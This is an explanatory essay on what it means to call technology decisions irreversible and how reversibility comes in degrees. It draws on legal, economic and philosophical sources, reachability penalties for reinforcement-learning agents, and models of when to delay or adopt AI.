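# Kinds and degrees of irreversibility in civilization-scale technology decisions

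## What it means to call a decision irreversible

Some decisions can be mostly undone. A company that sells a faulty heater can stop sales, collect the heaters and refund the buyers, and within a year or so most things are roughly as they were before. But if a developer builds over the last habitat of a species, paying a fine and replanting the site won't bring the species back. People call such a loss irreversible, and they usually mean the word as a warning to think harder beforehand.

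A civilization-scale technology decision is a decision to develop, release or adopt a technology whose effects reach most people alive or most who will live. One example would be deploying transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such decisions can become hard to undo in four ways. The first is ecological change, in which a technology pushes an ecosystem or the climate into a state from which it does not return. The second is technological lock-in, in which users stay with a technology because switching has become too expensive or too hard to coordinate. The third is informational irreversibility, in which knowledge or copies of a file have spread and no one can make the world forget the knowledge or withdraw the copies. The fourth is political entrenchment, in which arrangements make rules or holders of power hard for later majorities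 to remove.

Some people conclude that irreversible decisions need special authorization, such as a supermajority, a referendum or broad international consent, rather than an ordinary executive, company or simple-majority decision. They then have to explain which decisions count as irreversible, and the word is harder to define than it seems from the examples of the heater and the species.

### Every act is irreversible under some description

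In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues that because time runs one way, every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone for good. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can never use the land for anything else that May. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it. Sunstein repeated the point in *Irreversibility* (2010), which extends the discussion beyond the environment to public health and medicine.

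Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, observe that in another sense no change is irreversible, since with enough time, energy and resources somebody could in principle undo its effects. The word cannot distinguish between decisions if it applies to all of them or to none. If it applied to all, a rule requiring special authorization for irreversible acts would cover even a game of tennis.

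In *Irreversible loss* (2022), the political theorist Spiekermann considers the objection that the notion of irreversibility is empty, and answers that a sensible conception of it avoids the objection. In the abstract of an earlier lecture, *Irreversible Losses* (2019), he says that filling in a local pond might be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, yet people worry far more about the reef. Permanence cannot explain this difference, so he infers that an account of why irreversible loss is bad needs a substantive theory of what future generations will find valuable.

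### What people usually mean

On Sunstein's reading, environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm mean a large change for the worse in environmental conditions that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions, and neither does a minuscule lasting change in global temperature that does little harm. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious. Sunstein compares the rule that courts apply to preliminary injunctions, the orders that freeze a situation until a case is decided. To get one, the plaintiff must show harm that is both irreparable and serious. The drawback of this reading is that a special rule for irreversible harm becomes, more or less, a special rule for serious harm.

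Economists call a decision irreversible when it involves a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that the spender cannot get back. Advertising is the standard example. Office computers are partly sunk because they resell for much less than they cost, while a bank deposit or a bond is close to fully recoverable. The spender gives up the chance to wait for better information, and economists call the worth of that chance option value. A sunk cost need not be harmful, since a factory that turns out to be an excellent investment is as sunk as one that fails. New equipment that cuts greenhouse gas emissions is also a sunk cost, so Sunstein finds irreversibilities that both sides of the climate debate can appeal to, whereas campaigners tend to see them on only one side.

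A third meaning concerns things that no payment can replace. Sunstein argues that when people grieve over the extinction of a species of tiger, they mean that the species was unique and that its value is not on the same scale as money, not just that the loss is grave or expensive to compensate. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. Sunstein makes clear that this does not imply infinite value. Parents take some precautions for their children and skip others, and citizens will pay only a limited amount to save a species, but they do not think the money is equivalent to what they gave up. He borrows from environmental ethics the example of a wild river that people value for its origins and history, for which an artificial watercourse along the same route would not be an adequate substitute.

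Pols and Romijn reach the same conclusion by asking what a substitute is for. If someone breaks your snail tongs and buys you a new pair, you have lost nothing you cared about, because you valued the tongs for what they did. But if a community valued a sacred grove for itself, planting a new one does not replace it. They raise this doubt about the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, which permits destroying ecosystems if someone offsets the lost biodiversity elsewhere.

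Uniqueness alone would make the loss of the tennis afternoon count as irreversible, since that afternoon was unique too. The further condition, that people have reason to value the particular thing and would not accept a replacement, excludes it, but people can disagree about when that condition is met. Sunstein concedes that this conception is hard to put into practice and yields no definite rule.

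He keeps two of these meanings as distinct conceptions of irreversible harm: the economic one, which he thinks best fits climate change, and the one about qualitatively distinctive goods, which best fits extinction. His later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017) describes the losses that people call "gone forever" in a way that allows for both. In some cases nothing can restore the earlier state, while in others a remedy exists but is inadequate, or outsiders can never know whether it is adequate.

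### Describing and judging

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson instead separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense of "irreversible". For each, he identifies what kind of thing the word applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

The thermodynamic sense is the clearest case of pure description. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* explains that Max Planck, who called irreversibility the essence of the second law, meant that the system and its surroundings cannot both be fully restored. Reheating a cup of coffee restores the coffee but leaves burnt fuel behind, so by Planck's test the cooling was irreversible, whether or not anyone regrets it. The economic sense also looks descriptive, since whether a firm can resell its machines is a fact about the market for machines. The medical sense is harder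 to keep free of judgment. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible is comparing the patient with a healthy state and treating the departure from it as bad. Hardly any doctor would use the word for the lasting immunity that follows measles, although nobody can undo that either.

Arguments about technology and the environment tend to use "irreversible" both as a neutral term, as in physics, and as a warning, as in medicine. The law professor J.B. Ruhl criticized this in a 2007 blog post, *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, after discussions with Manson. He called "irreversibility" a buzzword that people used imprecisely and usually presented as bad, although it is neutral in systems theory. The danger is that people infer "this is a harm" from "this will last" without saying so. A lasting change can also be good, as most people consider the eradication of smallpox to be.

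### How researchers use the word

The best evidence on actual usage comes from *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review by Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025). They searched three databases of scientific literature in 2023 and found 14,705 distinct records. Using software that ranked the records by likely relevance, they screened about a third by hand, stopping when further screening added little, and then examined 996 articles in full. Irreversibility or reversibility played a real part in the argument, rationale or results of 91 of these, published between 1997 and 2023. Another 319 used the words only in passing.

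Of the 91 articles, 74.7% gave no explicit definition, though more than half used irreversibility or reversibility as a key criterion of the research. Among the articles that used the words in passing, 38.1% attached them to a warning. Buhr and colleagues conclude that irreversibility has become in this field what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and judges, as "cruel" does.

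They also found that authors use the word in two senses. Irreversibility is *relative* when it is tied to a timescale or to human concerns, so a change may be irreversible within a century but reversible over ten thousand years. It is *categorical* when no return is possible, and extinction is the usual example. The relative sense is only as clear as its timescale, and 18.7% of the articles gave no timescale or an unclear one. Other articles used very different timescales. Two influential studies of climate thresholds distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Even categorical irreversibility may not be absolute, because some biotechnologists say they will be able to bring extinct species back.

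Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on the definition used. Buhr and colleagues compare two definitions from glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment, the panel called a changed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In its sixth, it called a state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If farms pollute a lake in five years and it needs fifty to clear, the pollution is irreversible under the older definition, but not under the newer one for someone who plans by the century. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so a change that engineers could repair might still be called irreversible.

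Buhr and colleagues reviewed only English-language journal articles from the natural sciences and excluded work centred on human well-being, so their percentages describe ecologists and climate scientists and cannot be generalized to lawyers or engineers. There is at least one parallel in arms control, where irreversibility is among the least-studied concepts in the literature on nuclear disarmament, according to *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics*.

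### Irreversible for whom

Stating a timescale doesn't specify who is supposed to do the reversing. Pols and Romijn use this point to avoid the conclusion that everything, or nothing, is irreversible. They propose that a change is always irreversible *for someone*, and that how far it is reversible depends on the capacities, values and resources of the people it affects. In their example, a farming community's fertile soil erodes quickly. Soil forms again on a geological timescale, and restoring it is physically possible, but neither fact helps the farmers, who need to know whether *they* can get it back on a human timescale. Often they cannot, while a national government or an international organisation could, with money or technology. Pols and Romijn treat the point at which a community can no longer repair a change by itself as the most important threshold.

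A harm can therefore become less reversible without growing. A village that has just suffered a heavy financial loss may be unable to afford a repair it could have managed the year before. Ruhl described a similar problem for whole societies, "high-resistance irreversibility", in which the effort of getting back on track may exceed a society's social and economic capacity.

One problem with the relational account is that a state able to restore the soil may not do it. The villagers gain nothing from a repair that never happens, so any claim that a change is reversible has to name who can reverse it and give some reason to expect that they will. The problem is worse for civilization-scale decisions, because there is no one outside humanity to step in, and "we could reverse it" may mean that a few rich states could reverse it for themselves.

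### Revisable decisions and reversible consequences

Lawmakers have used the word in important texts without settling these questions. At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared in Principle 15 that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. "Damage" implies that the change is bad, but the "or" appears to include damage that is permanent but slight, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. Pols and Romijn add that the principle covers only environmental degradation, although the conference was also about development, so it leaves out lasting damage to communities.

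The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report on a project's environmental effects before going ahead with it. In the wording Sunstein quoted in 2008, the report must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", which could mean a felled forest or money already spent. The Supreme Court was no more exact in 1987, when it said that money can seldom remedy environmental injury and that the injury is often permanent or long-lasting, and so "irreparable". That description involves both uniqueness and duration, and Sunstein points out that the justices never explained the remark about money.

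Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made a more useful observation in a 1989 case under the same Act. He reasoned that officials who start building before they have studied the consequences are unlikely to tear the project down once the study is finished. They keep the legal power to cancel it but become less likely to use it.

Breyer's point depends on the difference between a revisable decision and a reversible consequence, which the word "irreversible" blurs. A decision is revisable if those in authority can lawfully change it later, even if its effects are permanent. A consequence is reversible if somebody can in fact undo it, whatever the law says about the decision that caused it. Either can exist without the other. If a legislature opens an ancient redwood forest to clear-cutting and repeals the law two years later, it has revised its decision, but the old trees are still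 gone. A minister who defends such a law by saying that parliament can always repeal it has not shown that its effects can be undone.

Suppose a constitution fixes a country's time zone and forbids anyone to amend the clause. The consequence is very easy to reverse, since technicians could reset the public clocks overnight, but nobody has the authority to order the change.

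## How reversibility comes in degrees

Workers can easily take down an overhead power line and leave the fields much as they were. They can also take down a dam, but the valley behind it may have been under water for decades, and the families who farmed it live elsewhere. The dam is an example of partial reversibility, in which people can undo some consequences but not others, or can undo all of them only at a cost, after a delay, or if a particular party acts. Many large decisions are like this, so it helps to say how reversible a decision is.

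### Verbruggen's three variables

The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". The meaning of these terms depends on the case. For a lake, someone first has to decide whether the function is to supply drinking water or to support the fish that used to live there, since it can recover one function without the other.

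On this account, reversibility runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute endpoint. As a rough example from city transport, a bus route is flexible because a council can move it within weeks. A tram line is rigid because moving it means writing off rails and depots. Demolishing an old quarter for a motorway precludes having that quarter again, even if the council later removes the motorway.

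Verbruggen judges reversibility by three variables: how long the impacts last, what it costs to undo them, and how far something else can replace what is lost. The variables affect one another. A polluted lake that would clear by itself in fifty years might clear in ten if someone pays to dredge it.

Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, once people have settled how good a substitute has to be. That cost changes over time. Cancelling the tram line costs little before the council signs the contracts and a great deal in the year after the line opens. Thirty years later it may cost less, because the rails need replacing anyway. A decision can therefore become easier to reverse as well as harder, so any estimate of the cost has to specify when the reversal would happen.

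### The same thing or only its function

Suppose a flood destroys a medieval bridge. Commuters want a way across the river, and a concrete bridge gives them one in two years at a known price. People who loved the old bridge cannot get it back at any price. The same loss is reversible for the commuters and irreversible for the others. Verbruggen accounts for this through substitutability, which depends on how much weight people give to a thing's strict identity and how much they give to its function. Some people may give weight to both, and accept a bridge rebuilt from the old stones as most of what they had before. Nobody can estimate how long it would take to reverse the loss, or what it would cost, until they have chosen the weights.

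Pols and Romijn worry that accounts based on how well a system functions, including Verbruggen's, may miss what communities value for its own sake. Their most extreme comparison is that the birth of one baby does not reverse the murder of another. This is a fair criticism of Verbruggen's definition, which mentions only function, but it has less force against substitutability, because a community can give identity all the weight. The harder problem is whose weights to use. A ministry that cares only about function will class more of its projects as reversible than the people who live beside them will, even though both may have applied the three variables correctly.

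### Who can reverse a change, and for how long

The three variables don't specify who would do the reversing. Pols and Romijn's relational account shows that a change a state can reverse may be permanent for a village. Parties differ in their ability to reverse a change partly because some have more money, but a rich party can still lack the legal authority or public support to act. Buhr and colleagues cite the ecologists James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, who observe that reversibility often depends on public support as well as cost.

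Decisions also differ in their reversal window, the period during which undoing them is still feasible. This window can be far shorter than the impacts. An antidote may work only in the first hour after a poisoning whose damage lasts for life. Verbruggen's time-dependent costs capture some of this, since a window closes when the cost of reversal rises above what anyone able to act would pay. They are less useful when the chance to reverse disappears all at once, as when someone throws away the last seeds of a crop variety.

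In *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?* ("Is this technology or can it be thrown away?"), the philosopher of technology Kornwachs (2021) suspects that a technology is harder to withdraw once it has spread deep into an existing one, as computers have in manufacturing, than when it is only starting to spread. He offers this as a question for research and does not test it.

### Withdrawing a technology

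Kornwachs calls a technology *weakly* retractable if people can replace it, or parts of it, with something that works at least as well, and can dispose of the old equipment at tolerable expense. It is *strongly* retractable if they can switch it off, dismantle it and dispose of it without much impairing the larger system around it. His example of strong retractability is an autopilot, which the pilot can switch off at any time because the pilot can fly the aircraft instead. The powered steering assistance in a fighter jet is not strongly retractable, because the pilot would lose control of the aircraft without it.

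He then distinguishes four levels at which people might withdraw a technology. In an aircraft, the autopilot's computer is a component and the autopilot is a subsystem. The navigation data and satellite link belong to what he calls the organizational shell, meaning everything around a device that the device needs in order to work. A refrigerator's shell includes a paid electricity bill, and a car's includes roads, fuel supply, spare parts, traffic law and driving lessons. The whole technology is the aircraft with its crew and flight plan, though someone studying air traffic would treat the aircraft as a subsystem.

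At each of the four levels, people may be able to switch the technology off, dismantle it or dispose of it. They may need a new technology to replace it, or an existing one may take over its work. Together these distinctions make a grid of 24 cells. Kornwachs ranks reversibility higher when people need no new replacement, when they can get as far as disposal, and when they can withdraw the whole rather than only a part.

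With this ranking, his paper uses "strong" in two senses. In his definition of retractability, it means that people can do without the technology. In his discussion of the grid, it means that they can replace the organizational shell or the whole system. Pilots can do without the autopilot, but it is only a subsystem, so switching it off doesn't show that anyone could do without aircraft.

The internet, too, is easier to change in part than to withdraw as a whole. Kornwachs classes it as strongly irreversible. A large share of the world's communication now runs over its cables and radio links, and he considers the consequences of withdrawing them unthinkable. But he also calls it structurally flexible, meaning that people can change or cut its internal connections without affecting its main function. Engineers can replace any of its cables, for example, while the network keeps running.

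Withdrawing a technology doesn't remove the effects it has already had. Kornwachs gives the examples of landmines, which would take about 500 years to clear at the pace he cites, and toxic waste dumps, which can do harm for about 1,000 years if left untreated. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), Bergen therefore treats a technology as fully reversible only if society can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable outcomes.

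Bergen ranks four practical ways of undoing what a technology has done by how close they come to going back in time and starting again, which is impossible. If a factory has poisoned a river, the closest is remediation, in which people remove the source of the poison and let the river recover by its own processes. Next is reconstruction, in which they remove the source and rebuild the damaged parts of the river themselves. Containment leaves the poison in place and shields people from it. Compensation only pays the victims, and Bergen is wary of claims that this makes a technology more reversible.

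Being able to stop using a technology can also conflict with being able to undo its harm. Bergen discusses partitioning and transmutation, a process under development that could in theory cut the lifetime of high-level nuclear waste to between 500 and 1,000 years. That would improve the chances of undoing the harm, but the process needs extensive infrastructure that a country might find hard to abandon. Bergen finds no common scale for the two abilities and leaves the balance between them to practical and political judgement.

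### Reachability, a formal measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, needed a number for reversibility in order to train software. They worked with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way if the reward takes no account of vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty that depends on how hard it would be to return to an earlier state. The measure behind that penalty is called reachability:

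R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here x is the present state, y is the state to return to, and N is the number of steps the return takes. E is the expected value, the average over chance outcomes, and "max" means that the agent follows the best available plan for getting back. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, each extra step lowers the result.

In the experiments with discounting, γ is 0.99. If the agent is certain to get back in 2 steps, reachability is 0.99², or about 0.980. If the return takes 50 steps, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and if no return is possible, it is 0. The penalty is one minus reachability, so the penalties in these three cases are 0.020, 0.395 and 1. Uncertainty about returning also lowers reachability. An even chance of returning in 2 steps or never gives a reachability of 0.490, which is lower than that of a certain return after 50 steps.

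These numbers depend heavily on γ, which in effect sets the timescale. At γ = 0.9, the return in 2 steps would score 0.81 and the return in 50 steps about 0.005. At γ = 1, both would score 1, because the formula then gives only the probability of ever getting back.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the measure counts only the time a return takes, so a one-step return that uses up all the agent's earnings still scores 0.99. The measure also leaves out harm that people suffer in the meantime, so a flood that drains after 50 steps gets the same score, 0.605, as a park closure that lasts as long.

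The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of an irreversible loss, reaching its maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a small simulated world, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere the box could still be moved. Neither choice allowed a return to the exact starting position, so both received the same penalty and the agent took the shorter route.

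Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the loss of reachability over all possible states, a measure they call relative reachability. Two vases, each either whole or broken, have four possible states. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 3/4. Agents trained with this penalty took the longer route around the box.

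The basic formula also requires a return to the identical state. An appendix gives a version with partial credit for reaching similar states, based on a distance that the designer chooses. Setting the distance between an old vase and an equally good new one to zero puts all the weight on function, in Verbruggen's terms. If every other state is infinitely far from the original, this version gives the same values as the basic formula.

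Another of their examples illustrates the reversal window. An agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Just after the action, the agent could still lift the vase off, so reachability is close to 1, but after the fall it is 0. A penalty based only on the state just after the action would miss the breakage, so Krakovna and colleagues also compare what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing more. An official can make the same mistake by judging a decision's reversibility only on the day it takes effect.

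Returning to the starting state can be the wrong aim. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a customer eating a dish is an irreversible change, and some penalties that measured change from the starting state led the agent to take the dish away before the customer could eat it. The agent stopped doing this when the penalties instead measured change from what would have happened if it had done nothing. Societies have a similar problem with any technology that has been in use for decades, because the world would have changed without it too.

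### Five questions and one score

Verbruggen's variables, along with who can act and for how long, give five questions to ask of any decision. The table scores Kornwachs's three cases on each question, where 2 means flexible, 1 means rigid and 0 means precluded. The scores are rough judgements based on his descriptions, and another assessor might change some of them by a point.

| Question | Autopilot in use on a flight | Steering assistance in a fighter jet | The internet |
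|---|---|---|---|
| How long do the effects last if nobody acts? | 2: until the aircraft lands | 1: as long as the aircraft is in service | 0: no end in sight |
| What does revoking cost? | 2: the pilot's attention | 0: in flight, control of the aircraft | 0: a large share of the world's communication |
| Can something else do the job? | 2: the pilot can | 2: engineers could fit another system | 1: yes for any part, no for the whole |
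| Who can reverse it? | 2: the pilot alone | 1: the air force and the manufacturer, but not the pilot | 0: nobody acting alone |
| How long is the window open? | 2: throughout the flight | 1: only while the aircraft is on the ground | 0: it closed as dependence grew |
| Total out of 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The jet seems moderately reversible with a total of 5, but that total doesn't match anyone's actual position. For a pilot in the air, no other system can take over, nobody can make the change and the window is shut, so the total is 1, all from duration. For engineers with the aircraft in a hangar, the cost score rises to 1 and the window score to 2, for a total of 7. Using the lowest score in each column instead of the sum doesn't solve the problem, because the jet and the internet would then both get 0, although an air force can replace the jet's steering assistance and nobody can withdraw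 the internet.

The autopilot's perfect score is only for stopping, the first of Bergen's two conditions. If it has flown the aircraft fifty kilometres off course, switching it off does not restore the fuel it burned.

Adding up the scores also treats a point of cost as equal to a point of delay, which may not be justified. Verbruggen finds cost-benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for the most complex ones, where the trade-offs are not mainly about money.

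Under a more cautious rule, one decision would count as more reversible than another only if it scored at least as high on every question and higher on at least one. By the scores in the table, the autopilot is more reversible than the jet's steering assistance, and the steering assistance is more reversible than the internet. But for the pilot in the air, the steering assistance and the internet both total 1. The steering assistance scores higher on duration and lower on substitutes, so neither counts as more reversible under this rule.

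## Why irreversibility can justify waiting

In the 1970s economists worked out one reason why a decision's reversibility should affect whether to take it, though reversibility alone can't settle the question. Their reason rests on option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can still change while they expect to learn something. The same idea is behind the economic one of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm.

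### The redwood forest

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the best-known version of the argument in 1974. In their example, as Sunstein recounts it, authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They can't yet assess the costs and benefits of logging, which would be practically irreversible.

Suppose today's best estimate slightly favours logging the forest. If the authorities keep it, they can still log it in ten years if they learn that the timber matters more than the hikers, but if they log it now, they can't restore it when they learn that wilderness has become scarce and precious. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible choice to account for the options it destroys, and that it is worth giving up something to wait for the missing information.

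The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, call it the irreversibility effect. People should make smaller irreversible commitments when better information is coming than when they have nothing more to learn. Fisher later set out three conditions: future costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. The reversible alternatives have extra value when, and only when, all three conditions hold.

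### A worked example

Suppose a government can deploy a new technology now or wait one period. Deploying now yields 10 at once. Later the technology brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.7 or a loss of 200 with probability 0.3. If the government waits, it gives up the 10 but learns which outcome to expect before choosing. For simplicity, later amounts count as much as early ones.

Deploy now: 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 20

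Wait: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

Deploying now is worth more than never deploying, which is worth 0, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. Waiting is worth 50 more than deploying now, entirely because of learning. A government that waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble one period later without the early 10, and deploying then would be worth only 10. Information raises this to 70. The difference of 60 is the option value, and it equals the expected loss that the government can now avoid. The calculation uses only averages, so the result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

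Now suppose people can undo a share r of the loss. Deploying now is then worth 20 + 60r. If they can undo half the loss, it is worth 50, which is still less than the 70 from waiting. Partial reversibility weakens the case for waiting, but in this example deploying now is better only if people can undo more than five-sixths of the loss, or about 83%. The same formula applies if r is instead the chance of undoing the whole loss.

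The size of the gain does not affect this threshold, because the government collects the gain whether it deploys now or later. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would still be five-sixths. The choice depends on how the early 10 compares with the loss that waiting could avoid. The size of the gain does matter if waiting means losing part of it for good.

### What waiting can lose

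Suppose waiting causes an unrecoverable loss L. Waiting is then worth 70 − L, and deploying now is better when r exceeds (50 − L)/60.

| Cost of waiting (L) | Value of waiting | Share of the loss people must be able to undo before deploying now wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 83% |
| 10 | 60 | 67% |
| 20 | 50 | 50% |
| 35 | 35 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 0% |

Once L passes 50, the government should deploy immediately even if it could never undo any of the loss.

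In climate policy, it can be hard to tell which choice is the reversible one. The judge Richard Posner argued that because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, modest emissions cuts now would buy an option to stop or slow warming more cheaply later. Sunstein accepts the argument but thinks it neglects the sunk costs of cutting emissions. He adds that a shift from coal to nuclear energy could also cause irreversible harms. Fisher, whose redwood example had seemed to favour caution, wrote that in the abstract it is unclear whether society should invest in controlling emissions sooner or wait while it learns more.

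Pommeret and Prieur describe several attempts to settle the question. Charles Kolstad's two-period model of 1996 gave no general answer, because the result depends on how fast the gases decay and how fast the equipment for cutting emissions wears out. In his simulations, uncertainty and irreversibility favoured weaker emission controls. He represented the irreversibility of pollution with a rule that emissions cannot fall below zero, and the planner never wanted them to. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found in 1997 that the irreversibility effect can fail. In Pommeret and Prieur's own model, the optimal level of pollution is higher than it would be without irreversibilities when environmental policy is cheap, and lower when it is expensive. It is lower with the parameter values they considered realistic.

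An irreversibility affects today's choice only if people could later learn something that would make them want to go back further than they can. This lesson from Kolstad's climate simulations applies well beyond climate.

Waiting can also prolong an existing danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, a laboratory that pauses remains exposed to whatever hazard its current systems pose. Another month of research is worth the delay only if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk from that month's exposure. This assumes that the laboratory then resumes its original path, but in practice it may have more computing power by then and move faster.

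### Counting deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the lives lost during a delay as a reason against waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

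His simplest model assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

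This compares launching now with never launching, much like comparing 20 with 0 in the worked example. Bostrom also considers launching later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Roughly, waiting makes sense while another year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die in an ordinary year, 2.5%. For an initial risk of 20%, his formula gives no delay if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about eight months if it removes 10%, and about two and a half years if it removes 50%. If it removes 90%, the best delay falls to about fifteen months, because research soon removes most of the risk.

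In the version closest to Arrow and Fisher, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan then depends on the results, with an early launch after passes and a later one after failures. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he suggests developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

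In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and reduces their interests to the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström cares about future generations, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people. In a note he posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall.

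The restriction matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living, while a delay of a few years would harm them comparatively little. In the worked example, if waiting means giving up 50, deploying now is better for any r above zero. If the possible loss rises from 200 to 2,000, deploying now is better only if people can undo more than 90% of it, and nobody can undo extinction. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count, very long delays can be best when they lower existential risk.

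Even for people now alive, adding up expected years may be the wrong test. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Then a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile under the simplest model, provided the rest live for 1,400 years. Few people who accept risky surgery for themselves would accept such a launch.

### Three models of adopting AI

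Bostrom assumes that a failed launch is final. Economists who model the spread of ordinary AI through the economy make weaker assumptions about switching back, and they disagree about how people find out that something is wrong.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it happens, each sector already using the technology finds with probability η (eta) that it cannot switch back. A sector should adopt when

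gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ (mu) is the probability currently assigned to a disaster ever happening, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. The right-hand side approaches zero as η does, and a sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one. In the worked example, 1 − r plays the same role as η.

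The estimated probability that a technology will cause a disaster falls as time passes without one. If that probability starts at 30%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes ten years on average to arrive, then ten years without one lower the probability to about 14%. The best approach is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

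Faster improvement can also justify slower adoption in the model when potential damages are large. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and a short delay reduces the total benefit less when growth is rapid. Private firms in the model adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

This learning requires only time, so a government could keep the technology out of every sector and still find out whether it was dangerous. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by contrast, assumes that people learn about harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so people learn nothing if no sector does.

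Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI also does damage of 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period for different prior probabilities of harm. Gans's January 2024 draft has misprints in two formulas, so these figures come directly from his payoff functions.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if people can switch back | Best first-period adoption if they can't |
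|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% |

Adoption loses on average in the first period once the probability of harm passes one-third. If people can switch back, learning whether AI is safe justifies that loss up to a probability of about 49%. If they can't, full adoption is best only up to about 21%, though some adoption can still be worthwhile at 35% because the government learns from it without committing the whole economy.

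The right assumption about learning for AI probably depends on the harm. Laboratories can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before its release, but they can't easily observe how years of relying on it affect schoolchildren. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of irreversible adoption, language models in secondary schools, fits Gans's account of learning at least as well as theirs.

People can learn about a technology without adopting it everywhere. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator either release a system immediately or test it in a restricted "sandbox" and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

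*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single firm, where the main danger is obsolescence. The firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. It can't recover the cost of full deployment, and the installed system gets only part of the benefit of later improvements unless the firm pays to rebuild it. A pilot costs much less, and the firm learns skills from it that it can use later.

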